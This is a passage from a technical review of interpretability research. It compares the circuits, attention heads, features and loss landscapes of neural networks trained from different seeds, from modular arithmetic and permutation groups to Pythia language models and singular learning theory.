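A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five items, and the network has to work out which single rearrangement has the same effect as two given ones in succession. Mathematicians call this set of rearrangements the group S₅. According to Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Chughtai and colleagues had proposed that such networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each permutation g, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. The network would score each candidate c by

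trace( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹) )

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the right answer. The Fourier method is a special case. Its matrices are rotations, and the trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2cos θ.

Stander and colleagues trained networks with the same design and found something different. In their account, a typical neuron checks whether the combined permutation sends a particular item i to a particular position j. Suppose b, the second permutation listed, acts first. The combined permutation then sends i to j exactly when b puts item i in the position from which a fills position j. The neuron gives the five positions values such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value of the position where b puts item i and subtracts the value of the position from which a fills position j, so the total is zero if the two positions match. Together, the checks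 for all 25 combinations of i and j identify the permutation. The permutations that send i to j form a coset, so Stander and colleagues call this a coset circuit.

They examined 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆, the group for six items. By their measure, more than 99.2% of the neurons had values that were more uniform within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the S₅ networks. Under their account, a neuron only has to distinguish zero from everything else, so replacing relu with the absolute value should help. Doing so lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is the number 1 or −1.

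Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained another 100 networks on S₅ and found both patterns in all of them. They explain this with small sets of vectors that a representation's matrices rearrange among themselves. In the simplest example, the matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions just as the permutations rearrange five items. A neuron built from such a set follows a representation and is also constant on cosets.

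To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the true accuracy of 100%. The program based on sets of vectors took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for most of the rest. The program based on cosets alone never guaranteed more than 0%. Wu and colleagues note that this is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may be based on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But they also ran Stander and colleagues' causal tests on a network that can't be using the coset method as described, and the results went in the same direction, so passing those tests is weak evidence for the coset method.

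Both sides of this dispute studied the same design on the same task and described the same neurons in different terms, so their disagreement is not evidence that networks learn two algorithms. More relevant evidence comes from 45 of Wu and colleagues' networks, for which their explanation visibly failed. These differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Some lacked part of the expected circuit. In others, neurons that should have shared a direction did not, and these networks had a higher loss and larger weights. Wu and colleagues suggest that these networks ended up in worse local minima. In this case, separate minima of one landscape seem to differ in mechanism, though perhaps only as clean and flawed versions of one method.

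### One algorithm in 154 or 254 neurons

Networks can also share an algorithm and spread it over very different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained fully connected networks to add modulo 31. They counted the neurons in use in the first hidden layer, which has 256, from the size aⱼ of each neuron's output weights:

effective number of neurons = (sum of aⱼ)² / (sum of aⱼ²)

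This measure equals 128 if half the neurons have equal output weights and the rest have zero. With Adam, a standard optimiser, the networks used about 154 neurons. Rescaling the gradients of all neurons in the layer to equal size before passing them to Adam, without changing their directions, raised the number to 254 and lowered test accuracy from 99.8% to 97.6%.

Weight decay concentrates the circuit by shrinking neurons whose gradients are too small to offset it. Adjusting only each neuron's weight decay had the same effect as equalising the gradients. Sager and colleagues also switched to equalised gradients after a network had already grokked. Within 300 epochs the network was using more than 95% of the layer, and its test accuracy stayed above 98% throughout. Training can therefore move a network from a concentrated circuit to a distributed one without first losing the solution.

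The evidence that the algorithm stayed the same is reasonable but weaker than for Nanda and colleagues' network. The Fourier formula explained only 57% of the variance in the ordinary networks' logits and 42% after equalisation, but the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every test pair. Changing the learning rule altered the logits about as much as changing the seed did. The correlation was 0.446 between two ordinary networks with different seeds, and 0.427 to 0.467 between networks trained with different learning rules. However, the equalised networks depended on more frequencies. With only the six strongest, their accuracy was 69%, compared with 86% for the ordinary networks.

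None of the networks used the Pizza algorithm. Their distance irrelevance was at least 0.976, and adding the Pizza formula explained almost no further variance. This agrees with what Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found for networks that, like these, receive the two numbers side by side.

Two networks with the same algorithm can respond very differently to further training or damage, depending on the size of the circuit. When Sager and colleagues retrained the networks on subtraction, the concentrated ones needed 640 epochs and the distributed ones 1,540, slightly more than the 1,410 needed to train from scratch. Much of the concentrated networks' advantage came from neurons that addition had left nearly unused. The distributed networks were more robust to missing neurons.

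### Frequencies that no reordering can match

Networks that share the Fourier method still differ in their frequencies. Nanda and colleagues list five networks that add modulo 53, and no two have the same set:

- 6, 9, 16 and 21
- 4, 13 and 16
- 13, 22 and 23
- 3, 14 and 15
- 10, 14 and 22

A frequency is how often a wave repeats as the input runs from 0 to 52. Reordering neurons or rotating the residual stream doesn't change it, so neither can turn one network's set of frequencies into another's. The minima are therefore not copies of one another in the sense of *Git Re-Basin*, even though most researchers would say that the networks run the same algorithm.

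Relabelling the numbers can change a wave's frequency. Modulo 59, replacing every number x with 7x turns a wave of frequency 17 into one of frequency 1, and addition still works because 7a + 7b = 7(a + b). McCracken and colleagues use this relabelling to compare neurons of different frequencies. But it is a symmetry of the task, not of the architecture. It rearranges the inputs and outputs, whose meanings are fixed, so neuron matching doesn't include it. It also moves the training examples to other places in the addition table, so it may not preserve the training loss.

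Even relabelling doesn't make all the networks equivalent, because it multiplies every frequency by the same factor, and no factor turns 4, 13 and 16 into 13, 22 and 23 modulo 53. This modulus has 26 possible frequencies, which gives 2,600 ways to choose three. These choices form 100 groups of 26, and relabelling can only turn a choice into another from the same group.

No one seems to have published measurements of the loss barrier between separately trained modular addition networks, with or without neuron matching, and the result is hard to predict. If the networks are narrow, averaging their weights would probably make neurons with different frequencies interfere with each other. In wide networks, the two circuits might occupy different neurons. The right answer would then still have the highest logit, because the logits are sums over frequencies, so a low barrier would not mean that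 the networks had the same frequencies.

A high barrier that remained after the best possible matching would be more informative. Two networks that are correct on the whole addition table are mechanistically similar by Lubana and colleagues' definition, so such a barrier between the two would be a counterexample to the group's conjecture.

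## Comparing language models trained from different seeds

Researchers can compare modular addition networks frequency by frequency because they know roughly what those networks compute. They don't understand any language model that fully, so they compare models trained from different seeds using partial measures, such as whether two models give the same answers, attend to the same words, represent the same features or depend on the same connections. These measures capture different kinds of similarity, and their results don't all agree.

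### Fifty Pythia models

Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of language models trained on a 300-billion-token collection of English documents. The original release had one training run for each size. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, making 50 runs with the originals. They also released about 7,000 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the training text, so these runs can't show which of the two causes a difference between models of the same size.

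The simplest comparison concerns outputs, the weakest of the four standards. Van der Wal and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured how often a new run chose the same answer as the original, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. With four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models agree on 62.5% of questions. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the 410M runs, where the training loss had spiked.

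The models therefore agreed less later in training than at step 1,000, even though most of them had improved. One possible reason is that language models first learn how common each word is, which is much the same in every run, and only later make more use of context. But small models may also give two answers nearly equal probability, so a trivial difference in weights can change which one they choose. Kappa alone can't show whether models disagree because they use different methods or because the answers were nearly tied.

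Comparing components across models requires a criterion for which ones correspond. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five: two components may do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to a similar region of weight space. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared around training step 1,000 in every size, but their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing.

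As Trott acknowledges, a head's attention pattern doesn't fully determine what the head does. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found a head in Pythia-14M that gives 76% of its attention from an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb", to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". It looks like a head for resolving ambiguity, and disabling the candidate heads made the model worse at this. But such heads in this small model were highly sensitive to the clue's position and part of speech, so two heads that match on one set of sentences could behave differently on another.

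### Attention heads in 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained their own models in the style of GPT-2, with between 7 million and 124 million weights. They used 26 designs that differ in the number of layers, the number of heads per layer, the optimiser and whether the model has layers of ordinary neurons between its attention layers. They trained 50 seeds of each design with two, four or eight layers and five seeds of each design with twelve. They compared heads as follows:

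1. Run two models on the same 100 prompts and record how much attention each head pays from each token to every token before it.
2. Compare a head in one model with every head in the same layer of the other, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no overlap. Average the result over the prompts.
3. Keep the best match, then average these best scores over all the other models.

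This comparison of attention patterns comes closest to the circuit standard, allowing for heads to be in a different order within a layer. It covers only part of what a head does, because the attention pattern shows which positions a head takes information from but not what information it passes on.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer in the eight- and twelve-layer designs was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the network. Allowing a head to match heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly. Several things affected stability:

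- **Depth.** The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.
- **Weight decay.** AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads more stable than Adam did in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all models without ordinary neurons. It made little difference in the other shallow models. The quality of the models' predictions hardly changed.
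- **Size of the query weights.** Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, which is what led Bali and colleagues to test AdamW.
- **Prompt length.** Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

Some of the effect of prompt length may come from the measure itself, because short prompts can make unrelated heads look alike. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same first row in its attention pattern. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another to the current token. On a two-token prompt, their patterns are (1, 0; 1, 0) and (1, 0; 0, 1), with a similarity of 0.5. On a 50-token prompt, the similarity of the same two heads is 0.02.

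The dip in the middle layers also has more than one possible cause. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours within the same model, so each has several potential matches in another model. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive, so each has fewer. Two models might both have many specialised heads in those layers that specialise in different things, but the dip alone doesn't show that the models use different overall methods.

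The unstable heads contribute to the model's predictions. Bali and colleagues disabled heads one at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. In later layers, disabling an unstable head tended to hurt predictions more than disabling a stable head in the same layer, although the correlations were small and noisy.

They also compared the residual stream using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether inputs that one model represents similarly are also represented similarly by the other. Rotating either model's activity doesn't change the score. The residual stream scored as more stable than the heads that write to it, which suggests that different sets of heads can produce similar combined results. But the two stability scores come from different measures, so the size of the gap means little.

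### Features that agree after a rotation

If a model's activations can point in a different direction in each run, researchers have to find the rotation between runs before comparing features. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) does this for nine seeds of Pythia-70m, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions.

McCann described the activity with sparse autoencoders. The encoder translates a model's activity into a few active features from a large dictionary, and the decoder rebuilds the activity by adding up the directions of those features. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of one seed's model and applied it to the others, first directly and then after a rotation. To find the rotation, he ran two models on the same text and computed the rotation that brought one model's activity closest to the other's.

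| Comparison with another seed | Without rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the dictionary | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activity | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The ranges cover different points in the network. An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activity. The dictionary was therefore useless at most points without the rotation. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which isn't surprising, given that the method of Theus and colleagues also needed rotations to match transformers.

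This comparison tests one part of the shared-algorithm standard, which is whether two models compute the same intermediate quantities, whatever direction they store them in. McCann concludes that models of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation. The table supports this less strongly than its first row suggests. If the features were the same, the correlations after rotation should be close to 1, but at most points, fewer than half of the features seem to match even moderately well.

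One of McCann's controls, on a toy transformer with 104,448 weights that checks whether brackets match, explains how the first row can be so high. The toy's dictionary explained 0.98 to 0.99 of the variance of another seed's activity after rotation, but it also explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the model's activity. A good reconstruction therefore shows mainly that the two sets of activity have similar means and covariances, and gives little information about individual features.

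McCann also used the toy model to test whether matching components play the same role in different networks. He aligned pairs of networks as well as possible, disabled each of ten components, and checked whether the damage in one network predicted the damage in the other. The correlation was between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the threshold of 0.99 that he had set in advance, even though the networks had almost identical outputs and shared the same fixed input and output weights.

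Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before applying any rotation, he compared the decoder directions of dictionaries trained separately on different seeds. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a match, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave corresponding directions nearly perpendicular, and even the best match among 4,096 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.16. Perhaps the similarity was high because the dictionaries started from the same random directions and stayed close to them.

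Dictionaries trained on the same model also vary with the dictionary's seed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained its Gemini dictionaries with new seeds and found matches for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, but only 54.5% in one of 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% for a dictionary of 15 features, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large dictionaries. An unmatched feature may therefore result from how the dictionary was trained rather than from the model itself.

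### Many circuits in one model

Circuit discovery has the same problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They used one model of each size, so they compared circuits within a model, not across seeds.

The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the answer is D. Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how common they are and built a set of prompts for each band, plus a mixed set. They then used an automated method called ACDC to remove every connection that had little effect on the output. They ran it three times for each model and set of prompts, each time with freshly sampled words.

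They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. To see whether the differences matter, they took the connections found in all five conditions as a core and added those found for only one band. The last column of the table below compares how much the added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions with how much they improved accuracy on the band itself.

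| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit elsewhere, relative to own band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The researchers also replaced the model's internal activity on a prompt from one band with its activity on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the substituted activity at least 94% of the time, as expected if both bands use the same computation.

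The overlap within a band is the important figure for comparing seeds. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions for the same band, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's prompts. If someone extracted one circuit from each of two seeds of this model, matched their heads and found an overlap of 0.38, that would be no evidence of a difference, because two extractions from a single model overlap no more than that.

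Overlap tests the circuit standard, but here it partly measures which of several workable circuits the search happened to keep. Testing a circuit on another condition tells us more about the computation, but it doesn't show that a model has only one mechanism, since the model may contain several that do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave that possibility open.

Their tests can detect a real difference. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer from memory. Disabling components confirmed that six of the models used separate routes for the two rules. In those six, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

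Ordinary language models can also use more than one mechanism for a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* varied the wording of a task in which the model names the person who receives something. For some pairs of wordings, neither wording's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other wording in any of the three models tested. So different circuits sometimes perform different computations, even within one model, and researchers need to test each circuit on the other's inputs to find out whether they do.

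A comparison across seeds would need the same tests, as well as repeated extractions from each model. More exact measurement also helps. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines ten training runs of Pythia-160m on four tasks and tests all 144 heads on all 1,000 prompt pairs for each task. This nearly eliminates sampling noise, but it can't remove the choice between circuits that work equally well.

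### Seeds that learn different rules

The clearest evidence that models trained from different seeds can differ qualitatively comes from their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers and looked at the whole spread of results instead of the average.

In the addition task, models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse with hints to mark the positions, and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained models of each size from 200 seeds. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that added them badly. The two groups appeared abruptly once models had at least three layers or two heads per layer. Beyond that point, the chance of success rose gradually with model size.

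The split might have been an artefact of counting an answer as wrong if a single digit is wrong. To check this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, which changes smoothly with the model's output, and still found the two groups.

They found a similar split in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, using 80 seeds, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, nearly every model scored about 0%. At 10%, some still scored about 0% while others reached 25% or more, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no such split at 10%. The distribution of language-modelling loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so the two groups were not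 visible in the loss.

These two cases may not involve different algorithms. The low-scoring Qwen models had failed to learn the answer format, so they lacked a skill that the others had. Their seeds also changed only the last layers and the training that followed, so comparing these models is a poor substitute for comparing full pretraining runs.

A third task is better evidence of different algorithms. Models learned to turn statements into questions, for which two rules fit all the question examples in the training data. One moves the main auxiliary verb, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They disagree on a sentence such as "My dog that can swim does bark":

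- The main-verb rule gives "Does my dog that can swim bark?"
- The first-verb rule gives "Can my dog that swim does bark?"

On test sentences like this, a model that always follows the main-verb rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the other rule scores 0%. The rest of the training data contained sentences whose structure encouraged one rule or the other. When 10% of those sentences favoured the main-verb rule, some of the models trained from the 80 seeds scored 0% and others scored 80% to 100%. Both groups still appeared when all of those sentences favoured the main-verb rule.

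Unexpectedly, larger models were each more systematic but did not all agree. When 90% of the sentences favoured the main-verb rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

This result meets the standard of behaving differently on altered inputs. It resembles the split among the fine-tuned BERT classifiers, although these models were trained from scratch. It is also compatible with the regular appearance of previous-token heads in Pythia, because those heads are useful for almost any text, whereas the question examples favored neither rule. Two models could learn the same basic heads but combine them into different rules.

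Comparing a few seeds can show what is typical, but it cannot reliably rule out a minority of runs that work differently. If one run in ten learned an unusual rule, a set of ten Pythia models would contain no example of it 35% of the time, and a set of five would contain none 59% of the time.

### Loss barriers between these models

None of these studies includes loss barriers between the models it compares in its main results. McCann came closest by aligning the weights of his toy networks, but he measured the distance between the weights, not the loss along the line between them. Theus and colleagues measured barriers between small language models, but not between any of the models described here. Nobody knows yet whether models with less similar heads or features also have higher barriers between them.

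The question-formation models would be good ones to study because their test scores show which rule each one follows. One could match pairs of models as closely as possible, including by rotation, and compare the barriers between models that follow the same rule with those between models that follow opposite rules. Higher barriers between opposite rules would extend the BERT result to language models trained from scratch. If the barriers were equally high in both cases, their height would be weak evidence of whether two models follow the same rule.

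## Whether the shape of one minimum reveals its algorithm

Some researchers hope to learn as much from the loss landscape around a single network as from the loss barrier between two.

### Sharp and flat minima

A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they raise it only a little. Researchers usually measure this with the Hessian H, a table of the loss's second derivatives with one row and one column for each weight. Near a minimum, a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. The eigenvalues of H give the curvature of the landscape along perpendicular directions. Two common measures of sharpness are the largest eigenvalue and the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues.

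The idea that flat minima hold simpler solutions comes from counting the bits needed to specify a network's weights. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used this approach in 1997 to measure the complexity of a trained network. A weight takes three bits to specify if the loss stays low across an eighth of its plausible range, and ten if the loss stays low across only a thousandth. An algorithm that constrains the weights less should therefore fill more of the landscape, and training should be more likely to find it.

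In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its function. Suppose a ReLU neuron with input weight a and output weight b has to return 1 for the input 1. Its squared error is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. At these minima, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2(a² + b²). This equals 4 for a = b = 1 and about 20,000 for a = 100 and b = 0.01, though both neurons give the same output for every input.

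The BERT classifiers provide a practical test. The researchers behind *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* wanted to know whether the barriers arose because the word-overlap classifiers sat in sharper minima. They let each weight w move by up to 0.00001 × (|w| + 1), searched for the highest loss within those limits, and computed

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss − original loss) / (1 + original loss)

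This measure allows larger weights to move further, which weakens the rescaling objection but doesn't remove it, since the measure still rises about 650-fold for the neuron above. A classifier's position between the two clusters predicted its resistance to the word-overlap shortcut far better than its sharpness did. Rescaling probably doesn't explain why sharpness predicted poorly, because all the classifiers started from the same pretrained weights. The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, though, because finding a classifier's position between them uses measurements of 100 networks, while calculating sharpness uses only one.

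### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

The Hessian also fails as a measure of volume. For the neuron above, it has one eigenvalue of zero, because moving along the curve ab = 1 leaves the loss unchanged. A volume estimate from curvature divides by the square root of the product of the eigenvalues, so a single zero makes the estimate infinite, and real networks have many directions with zero curvature.

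Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with this kind of redundancy, asks instead how quickly the low-loss region shrinks. Lau and colleagues applied it to individual minima. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a positive integer that is often 1. λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the allowed loss is halved. For a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, λ = d/2. Directions in which the loss stays flat, or rises more slowly than in such a bowl, make λ smaller.

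The losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂² both have a minimum at (0, 0). For w₁² + w₂², the region with loss below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂², the region is a cross along the two axes. Its area within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1 is 2√ε × (2 + ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| Allowed loss ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
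| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Each hundredfold cut in the allowed loss shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the cross only six- or sevenfold.

The coefficient also avoids the objection of Dinh and colleagues. Rescaling the weights can stretch or squeeze a small region only by a limited factor, which changes c but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues prove this for any smooth, invertible change of weights. The relu neuron, for instance, has λ = 1/2 at every point on the curve ab = 1. The proof depends on taking ε to zero, and rescaling can still change the volume at a fixed ε.

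### Estimating the coefficient

Measuring V(ε) directly is impossible in a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Take a small step that combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards w* and random noise.
3. Repeat thousands of times and discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps and compute

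estimate of λ = (n / ln n) × (average loss − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, an average rise in loss of 0.1 gives an estimate of about 462.

The method was accurate even with 100 million weights in networks without activation functions, where the true value is known from theory. For ordinary networks the true value is usually unknown, and the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. The estimate is too low if the steps are too small, and the sampler can diverge if they are too large. The estimate can also be negative if the sampler moves to a region with lower loss than its starting point. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing values between similar networks. In ResNet-18 classifiers, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even when the training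 loss was near zero.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a much simpler model, polynomials of degree up to 1,000, and found that the estimates fell below the theoretical value of about half the degree. This is probably because some coefficients hardly affect the loss on the short interval of inputs used, and the sampler can't distinguish a very gentle rise in loss from a flat direction. The paper instead suggests that restricting the inputs to this interval lets different coefficients produce the same function, but a polynomial's values on any interval determine all its coefficients.

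### From memorising to generalising

Singular learning theory predicts which of two solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner weighs every setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. Apart from smaller terms, it favours the region with the lowest free energy:

free energy = n × loss + λ × ln n

If two regions have equal loss and their coefficients differ by 2, then with 1,000 examples the learner favours the region with the lower coefficient by about a million to one. No one has proved that SGD favours such regions in the same way. Still, the formula suggests why a network might move from a memorising solution to a general one when both fit the training data, as happens in grokking.

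*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) compared networks that had learned to add modulo p with networks of the same design trained on a random operation, which they could only memorise. The estimated learning coefficient grew in proportion to p for addition and roughly with p² for memorisation. Up to p = 25, the memorising networks' values matched the number of training examples apart from a constant offset, as one would expect if each memorised answer constrains the weights separately. The quadratic fit was worse for larger p, and Panickssery and Vaintrob suspect this is because their networks were too small.

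*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* also followed the estimated learning coefficient during training and found that it tracked the test loss, although the calculation uses only training data. A reader objected that the estimate's early rise might just reflect the falling training loss.

That objection has less force against Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained two-layer networks, whose neurons square their inputs, to add modulo 53, using 100 seeds. The estimate of λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new pairs climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The Hessian's trace rose and fell with it until the networks had generalised, then began to rise again while the estimate of λ kept falling until it levelled off.

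λ and the Hessian trace can move in opposite directions because λ reflects how many directions affect the loss, while the trace reflects how steep they are. Changing the loss from w₁² + w₂² to 100w₁² lowers λ from 1 to 1/2 but raises the trace from 4 to 200. Cullen and colleagues think continued training did something similar, removing unneeded constraints and sharpening the rest.

Their theory supports this picture less well than their measurements do. For a network with K hidden neurons, their formulas give a coefficient of at most pK/2 for the memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for the generalising solution. The second value is always larger, so at face value the formulas predict a rise, but they aren't really comparable because the first holds the input weights fixed and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that the second value falls if the trained network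 effectively uses fewer than K neurons.

It is less clear whether the coefficient predicts when a network will change its solution. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add modulo 53, 168 of which grokked, and compared the change in free energy with the time each took to grok. The relation was in the expected direction but weak. In a second experiment, on very small networks that pass through several abrupt changes, the direction of the relation depended on how the analysis detected those changes.

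### Equal coefficients and different circuits

If the estimates are reliable, different values of λ for two networks show that the landscape has a different shape around each, but not that their algorithms differ. Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the width of the network, even though networks of every width learned to add. They infer that a wide network isn't just a narrow one with idle neurons attached. The wide network could still be using the same method with more neurons.

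Equal values of λ are even weaker evidence about the algorithm. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's experiments with p = 53, networks learned between four and seven circuits, each using a different frequency, yet their estimates of λ were all within about 10% of one another. Minima with different shapes can have the same λ. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2 both at (0, 0), where two valleys cross, and at (0.5, 0), where there is only one valley. Only m differs between the two points. In any case, the exponent measures how much freedom the weights have, not what the network computes with them.

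Nor does a low coefficient guarantee a simple algorithm. Lau and colleagues give a counterexample with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ × f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) × f₂(x)

Let f₁ return its input unchanged and let f₂ be a random lookup table. Near w = 1, the model computes f₁ and the squared error rises as (1 − w)², so λ = 1/2. Near w = 0, it computes f₂ and the squared error rises only as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. The lookup table has the broader minimum because of how the model uses its weight. Swapping f₁ and f₂ in the formula would swap their values of λ.

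Lau and colleagues offer the example partly in response to Joar Skalse, who had argued in 2023 that explaining a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for low λ is circular. They accept the point, writing that λ measures how hard a function is for a particular model to implement and that another model may rank the same functions differently. But they reply that such examples are contrived. In a real network, they argue, the weights define the computation themselves, more like "source code" than "tuning constants", rather than selecting from ready-made functions. Breadth and simplicity might then go together across many kinds of network.

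The modular addition results fit this reasonable conjecture, but comparisons between architectures already pose a problem for it. When Lakkapragada fitted sine-like data, a wide ReLU network meant to memorise had a lower estimated coefficient than a linear model built from waves, which was meant to generalise. The wide network's coefficient was small because so many of its weights were redundant.

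### How the region responds to the data

Researchers can get more information from the landscape by measuring each part of the network separately, on one kind of data at a time. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker et al., 2025) does this with susceptibilities, which in physics measure how strongly a material responds to an outside influence.

A susceptibility belongs to one component C, such as an attention head, and one token y that follows a context x. The method samples weights near the trained ones, as for λ, and computes

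susceptibility = −covariance( rise in overall loss from changing C, loss on y after x − overall loss )

Suppose three changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the token's loss relative to the overall loss by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. A negative value means that when changes to the head harm the model overall, they harm this prediction even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict y. A positive value suggests that the head hinders this prediction.

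Apart from a constant factor, a susceptibility approximates how fast the local learning coefficient λ for component C would change if y followed x slightly more often in the data. It therefore describes how the low-loss region would change shape in response to different data, which a single value of λ can't do.

Wang and colleagues studied a language model with three million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. They computed these for 260,000 tokens and plotted them in a few dimensions using UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The plot is long and thin, and they call it a rainbow serpent because different kinds of token form coloured bands along it.

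The serpent's length reflects whether the heads as a whole favour or oppose a token, and this direction accounts for 95% of the variation. The next most important direction accounts for 2.6% and separates out repeated sequences. A previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second together continue such sequences. As this circuit formed, between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent grew visibly thicker in that second direction.

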